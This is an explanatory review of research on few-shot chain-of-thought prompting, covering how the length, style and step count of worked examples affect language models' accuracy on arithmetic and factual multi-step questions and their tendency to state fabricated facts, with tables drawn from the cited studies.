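# Verbose reasoning in few-shot examples: accuracy on multi-step questions and the risk of fabricated claims

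## What is a worked example in a prompt, and what makes one verbose?

Few-shot prompting means showing a language model a few solved examples before the question it must answer. A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage (the prompt), computes which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. If the prompt contains three answered questions followed by a fourth without an answer, a likely continuation is an answer to the fourth in the same form.

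The writer of a few-shot prompt has to decide how much reasoning to put in each worked example, from a line of figures to a full paragraph. Longer examples might help a model answer multi-step questions, but they might also lead it to write longer answers, with more room for false statements. Most research on multi-step accuracy uses arithmetic, while most research on false statements uses factual questions, so a result on one kind of task may not hold for the other.

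### From solved examples to written-out reasoning

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A demonstration is a solved example. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 in these experiments because that was how many GPT-3 could take in at once. A zero-shot prompt contains none and relies on an instruction. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning, the usual method until then, does change them, through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Researchers call the adaptation to a prompt in-context learning, although Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training.

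Earlier few-shot prompts usually went straight from question to answer, and they did poorly on problems that need reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a chain of thought to each demonstration, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer. In their best-known demonstration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The worked answer first finds that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. Eight demonstrations in this style raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The gain depended on the problem and on the model. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without the reasoning on problems that took a single operation, and a version of Google's LaMDA with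 8 billion weights scored lower on GSM8K with the reasoning (1.6%) than without it (3.2%).

A model predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it, as the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes, so the reasoning has to come before the answer. Once the model has written that the cans hold 6 balls, that 6 is part of the input for the next step. A wrong number or an invented date also becomes input.

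Demonstrations are one way to obtain a chain of thought. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also produce one from a zero-shot prompt. More recently, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt contains no demonstrations.

### Four things that "longer" can mean

A multi-step question is one whose answer depends on several linked inferences, calculations or facts. Two small ones will serve here:

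- A library has 4 shelves with 12 books on each. Readers borrow 15 of the books. How many are left?
- Could Johann Sebastian Bach have heard Ludwig van Beethoven play the piano?

The table gives several correct worked answers. Each sentence before the final "The answer is" counts as one reasoning step, and the last column gives the number of facts in each answer that a reader could not get from the question.

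| Worked answer | Steps | Words and numbers | Outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, terse: "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 33." | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Library, verbose: "The library has 4 shelves with 12 books on each, so it starts with 4 × 12 = 48 books. Readers then borrow 15 of those books, which leaves 48 − 15 = 33 books on the shelves. The answer is 33." | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Library, more steps: "4 × 10 = 40. 4 × 2 = 8. 40 + 8 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 33." | 4 | 16 | 0 |
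| Bach, terse: "Bach died in 1750. Beethoven was born in 1770. The answer is no." | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Bach, verbose: "Johann Sebastian Bach was a German composer who worked in Leipzig from 1723 and died there in 1750. Ludwig van Beethoven was born in Bonn in 1770, twenty years after Bach's death. The answer is no." | 2 | 36 | 7 |

The terse and verbose library answers contain the same two calculations, but the verbose one uses nearly four times as many words. Verbosity is the amount of text used for a given amount of reasoning. The third answer splits the multiplication into parts, so it has twice as many steps, but it is less than half as long as the verbose one. An experiment that compares "long" with "short" demonstrations could therefore be varying either the number of steps or the number of words per step. Some of the best-known experiments on length varied the number of steps, so they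 are weak evidence about verbosity.

Wei and colleagues ran a small test of wordiness on arithmetic. One of them rewrote the eight demonstrations in a concise style that kept the calculations and dropped much of the connecting prose. With the largest LaMDA model, accuracy fell from 14.3% to 11.1% on GSM8K but rose by 1.4 to 2 percentage points on three sets of easier word problems. Two other team members wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions, with no instructions about style, and their versions scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. Switching authors therefore changed the score about as much as cutting words did. The test gives at most a hint that fuller wording helps on harder problems, and the model got most of those problems wrong with every style.

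The extra words in the verbose library answer only repeat information from the question, so anyone can check them there. The verbose Bach answer instead adds five facts that the terse one omits: Bach's nationality, his profession, his post in Leipzig, his place of death and Beethoven's place of birth. None of them affects the conclusion. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, Yu, He and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between closed-domain tasks, where the problem contains everything needed to solve it, and open-domain tasks, where it does not. In an open-domain task, a model without a document or a search tool has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training, so each additional factual claim is another chance to be wrong.

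The fourth sense of "longer" refers to the whole prompt, which can grow because each demonstration is wordier or because there are more demonstrations. Four terse library answers total 40 words and numbers, not counting the questions, which is about the length of one verbose answer, but they show the model four problems instead of one.

### Fabricated claims and other mistakes

A fabricated claim, or hallucination, is a statement presented as fact that neither the supplied text nor the world supports. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the term is usable only after someone has specified what counts as true for the task and which source prevails if two disagree. In one of their examples, a model summarizes an article reporting that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but writes that revenue exceeded them. A reader can find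 this error by checking the article alone. In another, a model with no document to read is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami. Finding that error requires an outside record showing that Jon Fosse won.

An answer can also be unfaithful to its source without being fabricated. Suppose the prompt contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer contradicts the passage but is true of the world.

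A faulty calculation differs from a fabricated claim. Wei and colleagues reproduce a LaMDA answer about 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns on every rose, in which the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600. The equation is false, but the model took the right numbers from the question and only multiplied them incorrectly. An external calculator can fix this kind of error, and passing the equations to one raised PaLM 540B from 56.9% to 58.6% on GSM8K. A calculator can't supply a fact such as the year of Bach's death. However, the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) discusses self-contradictory reasoning as a form of hallucination, so a reported hallucination rate may include errors of logic.

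How often each kind of mistake occurs depends heavily on the task. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,002 chains of thought that three models wrote from few-shot prompts. The questions required both knowledge and reasoning. Annotators judged separately whether Wikipedia passages supported each factual step and whether each inference followed from the steps before it. In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacked full support, while 18.5% contained a logical error. The first figure overstates fabrication, because a search can miss the right passage. When the researchers checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand, 19 were false and 21 were true. Even so, factual problems were much more common than logical errors on these questions.

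In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied models that were given the relevant passages and found that the type of error depended on the type of question. When the task was to link facts across passages, at least 97% of errors involved mishandled evidence, such as an unsupported claim or a fact attached to the wrong person. On questions from logic and admissions exams, at least 98% of errors were failures of reasoning. A study limited to exam logic or arithmetic will therefore turn up few fabricated facts, however long the answers are.

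### Right answers that rest on false facts

Suppose a model answers the Bach question in the verbose style but puts Vienna where Leipzig should be. Two of its seven outside facts are false: that Bach worked in Vienna from 1723, and that he died there. The final answer, "no", is still correct, so a test that marks only final answers gives full credit. Factual precision, the share of a text's separate factual claims that evidence supports, is five out of seven, or 71%. A model might also give both dates correctly and then conclude "yes", which would be a wrong answer with a factual precision of 100%.

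Even when a conclusion depends on a fact, getting that fact wrong may not change the conclusion. If the model says Bach died in 1757 instead of 1750, it can still correctly conclude that Beethoven was born after Bach's death. In other cases, the error changes the conclusion. Jacovi and colleagues give a chain that compares the populations of Texas and California, states a false figure for Texas, and validly infers from the two numbers that Texas has more people.

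False steps seem to lead to right answers more often when the answer is easier to get by luck. This is rare in arithmetic problems where the answer can be any number. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from LaMDA that reached the correct answer on GSM8K and found one or two that did so by chance (the main text and the appendix give different counts). In one of the problems, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go to eat. The model calculated that each group was 12 and gave 12 as the number left, without subtracting. In the arithmetic experiments of *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), 1.2% of samples had a wrong intermediate step and a right final answer.

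Factual questions look worse. *Cofca* (2024), a set of questions that chain several facts together, examined a tiny sample of 20 correct answers from GPT-4 and found that about 4 rested on wrong intermediate answers. In a larger sample, Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is a share of flawed chains rather than of correct answers. Pham and colleagues also chose test cases on which automatic judges had disagreed, so their figure should not be read as the rate for ordinary use. It does show that in this kind of task a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps are sound.

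The answer format also matters. Wei and colleagues noted that models are more likely to reach the right answer by accident on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) similarly found that, in later models, a mistake such as miswriting a molecule's formula does less damage when the model picks from a short list than when it must produce a number. Accuracy is therefore a fair proxy for the quality of reasoning in arithmetic, but factual questions require separate measurements of accuracy and factual precision.

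### From the demonstration to the answer

A prompt writer can check every fact in the demonstrations, so the concern is the model's answer to a new question. Suppose a prompt contains the verbose Bach answer and then asks about two little-known painters. If the model follows the pattern, it will give a nationality, a workplace and a starting year for each painter, whether or not its parametric knowledge includes those details.

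For this to happen, two things have to be true. First, a longer or more detailed worked answer in the prompt has to make the model's own answer longer or more detailed. Second, the additional text has to change how often the final answer is right, or how many of the statements leading to it are false. The hoped-for gain in accuracy can come about in the same way.

Many studies test only the second link. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026), for example, compared models' answers to short factual questions with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped the models recall more correct answers. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an invented fact in its chain of thought, its final answer was also more likely to be false. The comparison did not test the length or style of demonstrations, so the finding is a reason for caution about verbose few-shot prompts only if verbose demonstrations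 lead a model to write longer reasoning with more factual claims.

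## Does a model copy the length and style of the examples it is shown?

Language models usually copy the length and layout of the demonstrations in a prompt. They also pick up the tone and style of reasoning, but keep some of their default style. Demonstrations rarely provide a skill or fact that the model did not learn in training. Most of the evidence comes from classification, open-ended chat requests and arithmetic, so applying it to factual questions like the one about Bach is an extrapolation.

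### Format matters more than correct labels

Suppose a model must label financial news as positive, negative or neutral, and one demonstration in its prompt pairs "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price" with "neutral". The pair shows what the texts look like, which labels exist, where the label goes, and which label is correct for this text. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, changed these features separately to see which the models used. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The standard prompt had 16 demonstrations.

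"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" replaced the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones from the same set. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from the examples on multiple choice, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

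Other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the input texts for unrelated ones lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues suggest that a series of paired texts and labels leads the model to mimic the format and complete the next pair.

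These labels were short and contained no reasoning, and the models had probably learned from training to tell good news from bad. There were also exceptions to the averages, such as one set of financial news on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. The result supports only the narrow conclusion that a model can use the form of a demonstration and be largely unaffected by whether the answer shown is correct.

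The layout of examples can also lower accuracy. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave small models two solved examples before each question from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 88% with no examples. When the two examples were in the same message as the question, it scored 75% to 78% under three wordings of the prompt and 37% under a fourth. When the same examples were presented as earlier turns of a chat, it scored about 89% under all four wordings. Another model, Falcon3-3B, did equally well with both layouts. In an experiment on verbose examples, a change in accuracy could therefore come from the layout rather than the verbosity.

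### In-context learning as inference of a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) offer one explanation for this sensitivity to form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their account, each document a model learns from has a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which kind of document it is in.

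A few-shot prompt sets the same problem. Take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose only two concepts are possible, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and they start out equally likely. If each example is ten times as likely under the nationality concept, the odds in its favour are 10 to 1 after one example and 1,000 to 1 after three. The occupation concept then has almost no weight in the average, and "Polish" becomes the likely continuation, although the examples have only affected which of its existing patterns the model continues.

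The difficulty is that a prompt makes a strange document. Ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the prediction becomes the best possible one if every rival concept satisfies this condition:

D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ > ε(start) + ε(join)

k is the length of an example, and Dⱼ measures how much its j-th word helps separate the true concept from the rival. The two terms on the right are the errors from starting a new example and from the join before it. A longer example adds terms on the left but none on the right, so longer examples should help. The proof assumes a simple statistical process for generating documents and a model that has learned that process perfectly.

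They also tried the idea on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. All the test passages were 200 to 300 characters long.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 short (200–300 characters each) | 69.8% |
| 5 long (500–600 characters each) | 70.7% |
| 5 short, each given twice | 69.6% |
| 10 different short ones | 71.4% |

Longer examples helped a little, even though they matched the test passages less well. Repeating the short examples until the prompt was about as long did not help, so the gain came from the new text. However, the differences are small, and the long examples contained longer passages, not longer reasoning.

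Words in a verbose worked answer that merely restate the question are closer to the repeated passages than to the new ones, because they add little evidence about the task. They do add evidence about style, however. If three answers in a row use full sentences with background details, the document is more likely to continue in the same way. Xie and colleagues did not test style, but their account predicts that a model will copy it.

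### Length

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of example length in arithmetic. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on text limited to US elementary-school material, up to grade 5, and then tuned it for chat. The test questions came from MathCAMPS, a set of maths problems sorted by school grade. The prompts used the same solved questions in three styles: full sentences, equations only, and the final answer only. For example, in a problem where Leo finds 27 stones, receives 11 and gives away 13, the full-sentence version explains the addition and then the subtraction.

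| Demonstrations | Mean output (characters) | Accuracy, up to grade 5 | Accuracy, above grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 352 | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Prose | 374 | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Equations only | 99 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers only | 41 | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model's answers became much shorter when the demonstrations were short. Li and colleagues give the same mean lengths (374, 99 and 41 characters) for both the demonstrations and the outputs, so it is less clear how closely the lengths matched. The figures probably describe the outputs, since the answers-only demonstration they print, "Answer: 100", has just 11 characters.

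The prose demonstrations added 2.8 points on questions up to grade 5 and nothing above that level, while the two shorter styles did worse than no demonstrations. The gap of nearly 20 points between prose and equations on the easier questions can't be attributed to length alone, because the equation style was both terse and unfamiliar to the model. The prose demonstrations were designed to resemble the model's usual answers, and it already wrote prose of about the same length without any examples. The comparison also covers only this one small, chat-tuned model.

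Li and colleagues also tried replacing the demonstrations of the style with an explanation of the method. Unlike the demonstrations, the explanation changed neither the model's responses nor its accuracy.

Models also copy the length of their examples when answering open-ended requests. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested untuned models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They compared plain demonstrations with three they had rewritten in a fuller style. A plain answer to a question about renewable energy might be a bare list beginning with solar and wind. The fuller answer restates the question in a friendly way, gives detailed numbered points, and ends with a summary. Llama-2-7b's answers averaged 87 words after the plain demonstrations, 200 after the fuller ones, and 162 with no demonstrations.

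The fuller prompt also contained general instructions about how an assistant should behave, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole difference. A second comparison gives better evidence that the style of the demonstrations determines the length of the answers. When Lin and colleagues replaced the three fuller demonstrations with three others, the average answer from another model, Mistral-7b, went from 186.3 words to 185.9.

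*GRAD* (2025) reports a similar effect on reasoning tasks. Its method generates short, focused demonstrations. The model wrote more concise answers with these than with demonstrations retrieved from a collection, and fewer of its answers reached the limit of 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The two kinds of demonstration also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

Copying gives only rough control over length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) used single demonstrations of various lengths to help models hit a target length when writing summaries and biographies. The demonstrations helped more when the model also received feedback on length as it wrote than when the prompt only stated the target. Older models, at least, also tend to copy the number of reasoning steps in the examples. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a separate effect in reasoning models, where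 extra context can shorten the chain of thought.

### Tone and confidence

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether demonstrations could make an untuned model behave like an assistant. They first examined what tuning changes by taking a tuned model's answers and checking, token by token, what the untuned version would have written next. The two agreed on the most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the untuned model's top three at 92.2%. Most of the large differences were in stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank". Words that carried knowledge, such as the name of a dog breed, were mostly ones the untuned model would have produced too.

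This comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because at each position the untuned model could see everything the tuned one had already written. Still, it fits the results with demonstrations. Three examples and the general instructions were enough to make Llama-2-7b write like an assistant, and GPT-4 rated its answers 4.65 out of 5 for engagement, up from 3.23 with plain examples. The factuality rating also rose, from 3.56 to 4.16, but GPT-4 gave each answer one overall score rather than counting true and false claims, so the rating gives little information about factual precision.

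Later work found limits to this approach. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Tuned models usually beat untuned ones that had the same three demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues then adapted the random-label test by replacing whole answers in the demonstrations instead of labels. The table gives first-turn scores.

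| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without the questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Demonstrations with only answers worked almost as well as complete ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing what an answer looks like. Pairing a coding question with the answer to a different coding question kept the style but made the content wrong, and scores were close to those with no demonstrations. Answers of a different type, which also had the wrong style, led to far lower scores. Wrong answers in demonstrations therefore matter in open-ended writing, unlike most of the wrong labels in the classification tests.

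A model can follow its examples so closely that it does worse on a second turn when the examples contain only one. With single-exchange demonstrations, the untuned version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn but 5.04 on the second. The tuned version scored about 9 on both. When Zhao and colleagues extended the demonstrations to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose by only 0.13. They conclude that in-context learning overfits to the style of the examples.

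Researchers also use demonstrations to set how confident an answer sounds. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) tried to teach a model to match its wording to its own confidence, using about 50 demonstrations. It added "I'm sure" to an answer only if the model had given the correct answer a probability above 0.5, and a hedging phrase only if the probability was below 0.5. If every demonstration includes "I'm sure", the model can't learn this rule from them. If it copies the phrase, it will sound equally sure about facts it knows and claims it has made up.

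A prompt can also discourage a single style. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used instructions and five demonstrations to get bare answers, full sentences or a chain of thought. It varied the sentence structure of the full-sentence demonstrations so that the model would vary its phrasing too.

### Uniform and mixed reasoning

Mixed styles may be less useful when the demonstrations contain reasoning. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (Jin and Lu, 2024) introduces ECHO, a method that makes the reasoning in a set of demonstrations more alike. It begins with chains of thought that the model wrote without examples. It then removes the reasoning from one demonstration, has the model rewrite it with the others as examples, and repeats this for each demonstration. The method depends on the model copying the style of its examples, and after a few rounds most of the answers open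 with the same kind of phrase, such as "First, we need to add".

On ten sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 82.0% with four rounds of ECHO, 80.9% with handwritten demonstrations, and 79.2% with Auto-CoT, an earlier method designed to keep demonstrations diverse. Jin and Lu chose four rounds after comparing several settings on these same tasks, which probably inflated the 82.0% average. With one round, their original setting, ECHO also averaged 80.9%. On Mixtral-8x7B, ECHO again beat Auto-CoT but scored slightly lower than handwritten demonstrations, 74.0% to 74.8%. GPT-4o gained almost nothing on GSM8K, scoring 92.4% with ECHO and 92.3% with no demonstrations.

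More uniformity did not always help. After 32 rounds, the model began to combine several steps into one complicated equation. When Jin and Lu mixed arithmetic with yes-or-no commonsense questions and looked for one style to suit both, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2% on arithmetic and from 59.7% to 58.0% on the commonsense questions.

Jin and Lu also ran the handwritten arithmetic demonstrations through ECHO. One original answer reads "There are originally 3 cars. 2 more cars arrive. 3 + 2 = 5." After three rounds of rewriting, the answer contained the same calculation but mentioned the parking lot twice, and it had grown from 12 words and numbers to 24. The other two answers printed in the paper also became longer. GPT-3.5 started with only terse examples, so it must have added some of the extra words itself. The original demonstrations worked better than the rewritten ones. Since the rewriting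 changed more than length, this is only a hint that extra words don't help on easy arithmetic.

### Skill and knowledge

A model can copy a method of reasoning and still be bad at carrying it out. In one task from the ECHO experiments, several people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The handwritten demonstrations count the flips and check whether the total is even, while ECHO's generated demonstrations track the coin after every person. GPT-3.5 scored at least 95% with either method. Mixtral scored 97.0% with counting but only 73.8% with tracking, and Jin and Lu suggest that it is worse at keeping track of the coin.

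Demonstrations can bring out a skill that a model has but does not use. For example, chain-of-thought demonstrations roughly tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K. Demonstrations help much less when the model has not learned the skill in training. In the LittleLearner experiment, accuracy on problems above grade 5 stayed at about 6% with the prose demonstrations. However, those worked solutions only covered material up to grade 5, so this is a weak test of whether examples can teach something new. Xie and colleagues tested this more directly with artificial data and found that in-context learning failed when the prompts followed concepts absent from training.

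Examples also seem unable to supply knowledge the model lacks. A verbose example answer about Bach doesn't tell the model where a little-known painter was born. A model without the relevant fact may still produce a sentence of the right form. Asked "What is Schrödinger's cat?", the untuned LittleLearner model, whose training text excluded such topics, answered that it is "a cat with two faces".

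## Do examples with more reasoning steps raise accuracy on multi-step questions?

Examples with more reasoning steps usually raised accuracy on arithmetic, at least for the large models of 2022 and 2023. In the two best-known experiments, they raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 5 to 13 percentage points. Accuracy on easier arithmetic rose less and sometimes fell, and results on factual questions were less consistent. Both experiments also changed other things along with the number of steps.

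### Choosing the problems with the longest solutions

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, asked which solved problems make the best demonstrations. They expected long solutions to work well because a hard problem tends to contain easier ones. They counted each line of a solution as one step and chose the eight GSM8K training problems with the most steps. These "complex" demonstrations averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the eight handwritten ones from Wei and colleagues and 2.8 for eight drawn at random from the training set.

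Fu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models with 175 billion weights each: text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and code-davinci-002, a related model for writing code. Every prompt also contained the phrase "Let's think step by step". Besides GSM8K, the arithmetic tests included MultiArith, which has easier word problems, and MathQA, whose worked solutions contain many errors. MultiArith has no worked solutions, so the researchers picked its longest questions and wrote the reasoning themselves.

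| Model | Demonstrations | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Handwritten | 48.1% | 90.8% | 30.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Random | 49.7% | 89.5% | 34.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | Complex | 55.4% | 94.2% | 36.0% |
| code-davinci-002 | Handwritten | 61.0% | 95.8% | 29.3% |
| code-davinci-002 | Random | 60.4% | 97.3% | 40.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | Complex | 66.6% | 95.8% | 47.3% |

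Fu and colleagues measure their gains against the handwritten demonstrations, which came from none of these test sets. The random demonstrations are a fairer baseline because they came from the same training sets as the complex ones. The choice of baseline makes little difference on GSM8K, where complex demonstrations beat random ones by 5.7 and 6.2 points. On MathQA, switching to the random baseline cuts the gain for code-davinci-002, the largest in the table, from 18 points to 6.8, and the gain for text-davinci-002 from 5.9 points to 1.2. On MultiArith, code-davinci-002 did slightly worse with complex demonstrations than with random ones.

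Code-davinci-002 also wrote more reasoning steps on GSM8K and MathQA when the examples had more steps.

Small wording changes also affected accuracy. On 200 GSM8K questions set aside for development, switching to complex demonstrations raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Replacing "Q:" with "Question:" then raised it by another 4 points.

### Steps, examples or sheer length?

A prompt with eight long solutions has more steps per example than one with eight short solutions, but it also has more steps in total and more text. Fu and colleagues ran three controls to separate these factors, again on sets of 200 questions, so each question is worth half a percentage point. The table shows the GSM8K results.

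| Demonstrations | Steps in the whole prompt | Characters per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with 9 steps each | 72 | 74 | 58.5% |
| 24 with 3 steps each | 72 | – | 51.0% |
| 8 that make the longest prompt | 59 | 112 | 57.0% |
| 8 with 9 short steps each | 72 | 36 | 51.0% |

The 24 short demonstrations contain as many steps in total as the eight long ones but scored 7.5 points lower, so the total number of steps can't explain the gain. Results on MathQA were similar, with 37.5% for 19 short demonstrations and 42.5% for eight longer ones.

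The longest prompt is a weaker control on GSM8K. It had about 12,600 characters, against 8,400 for the prompt with the most steps, but their accuracy differed by only three questions. Most of the extra text was probably longer questions rather than reasoning, since multiplying steps by characters per step gives about 6,600 characters of reasoning in the longest prompt and 5,300 in the other.

The same control is more informative on MathQA. The longest prompt had 32 steps of 137 characters, and the prompt with the most steps had 45 steps of 52 characters. The longest prompt contained nearly twice as much reasoning text but scored 31.0%, against 42.5% for the prompt with the most steps, so longer steps did not make up for having fewer of them.

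The last row of the table comes closest to a test of verbosity. Halving the text per step, with the number of steps unchanged, lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 51.0%. On MathQA, going from 52 characters per step to 37 lowered it from 42.5% to 30.5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps per demonstration matters most, provided that each step has a moderate length. That condition is important, since very terse steps lowered accuracy on GSM8K as much as cutting each demonstration from nine steps to three. However, the method selects existing solutions and does not rewrite them, so the terse demonstrations probably used different problems, and their steps may be shorter because the calculations are easier.

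Complex demonstrations kept their advantage when the layout of the steps changed. Fu and colleagues separated the steps with line breaks, full stops, semicolons or numbered labels. Complex demonstrations beat simple ones by 10 to 15.5 points on GSM8K under all four layouts, and by 2.5 to 8.5 points on MathQA.

Choosing demonstrations by question length worked less well. On GSM8K, demonstrations with the longest questions gave 52.5% accuracy and those with the shortest gave 49.0%, a gap of seven questions. On MathQA, choosing the training problems most similar to each test question gave 69.5%, against 42.5% for complex demonstrations. This method had an unusual advantage there because many MathQA test questions are near copies of training questions with different numbers. On GSM8K it scored 56.0%, slightly below the 58.5% for complex demonstrations.

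### Factual questions and smaller models

Fu and colleagues also tested StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require a model to combine several facts, like the question about Bach and Beethoven. In two smaller tests, models had to work out dates or compare penguins described in the question. For all three, they again selected the longest questions and wrote the reasoning by hand.

| Model | Demonstrations | StrategyQA | Dates | Penguins |
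|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Handwritten | 66.9% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | Simple | 71.1% | 76.4% | 61.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | Complex | 77.0% | 82.4% | 79.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | Handwritten | 73.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | Simple | 74.4% | 83.2% | 69.8% |
| code-davinci-002 | Complex | 73.9% | 86.8% | 80.8% |

On StrategyQA, text-davinci-002 scored 10.1 points higher with complex demonstrations than with the handwritten ones. Simple demonstrations raised its score by 4.2 points, so complexity accounted for the other 5.9. Code-davinci-002 gained only 0.8 points from complex demonstrations and did slightly better with simple ones. On the date and penguin tasks, complex demonstrations clearly beat simple ones, but they beat the handwritten ones by at most 2.8 points and once scored slightly lower.

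StrategyQA is the only one of these tests that relies heavily on knowledge stored in the model's weights, and the two models' results on it conflict. It is also a poor test of the effect of step count, because the researchers selected its demonstrations by question length, a method that had worked only weakly on GSM8K. They graded only the final yes-or-no answer, not the facts in the reasoning.

Small models did not benefit. On MultiArith, text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 3.8% with handwritten demonstrations and 3.3% with complex ones. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 51.5% and 51.3%. On GSM8K, Flan-T5's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 21.0% with complex demonstrations, but random demonstrations also gave 21.0%. Chain of thought in general also helped only large models at first.

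### Voting among the longest answers

Fu and colleagues applied the same idea to the model's own output. They modified self-consistency, an existing method that has a model answer a question many times, with some randomness, and takes the most common answer. They sampled 50 answers and took the most common one among those with the most reasoning steps.

Suppose a model answers the library question from earlier six times. Three answers have one step and give 48, the number of books before any borrowing. The other three add a subtraction step. Two of them give 33, and the third gives 23 because of a subtraction error. A vote among all six answers picks 48, but a vote among the three longest picks 33.

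Voting usually worked best among the longest 30 to 40 of the 50 answers. Voting among the answers with the fewest steps was always worse than voting among all 50. Fu and colleagues suggest that short answers more often use shortcuts that happen to work on some problems but fail on others.

The gains on the full test sets were small. With complex demonstrations, text-davinci-002 rose from 71.5% to 72.6% on GSM8K and code-davinci-002 from 82.6% to 82.9%. On MathQA the gains were 0.7 and 1.4 points. The gain on the 200 development questions was 4 points, which suggests that much of that gain came from tuning or chance. The results also compare answers of different lengths to the same question, so they do not show that lengthening a given answer would improve it.

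### Adding steps to the same examples

Selecting different problems changes both the content and the length of the demonstrations. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by keeping the same problems and lengthening the solutions. They had GPT-4 rewrite the reasoning in five ways and counted each type of rewrite as one added step. A step here is a kind of activity that may take several sentences, rather than a single line as in the earlier experiment.

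| Method | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | Explanations of key words | Tokyo is the capital of Japan |
| Read the question again | A restatement of what the question asks | We need the money Mark has left |
| Repeat the state | A summary of the situation so far | The coin is now tails up |
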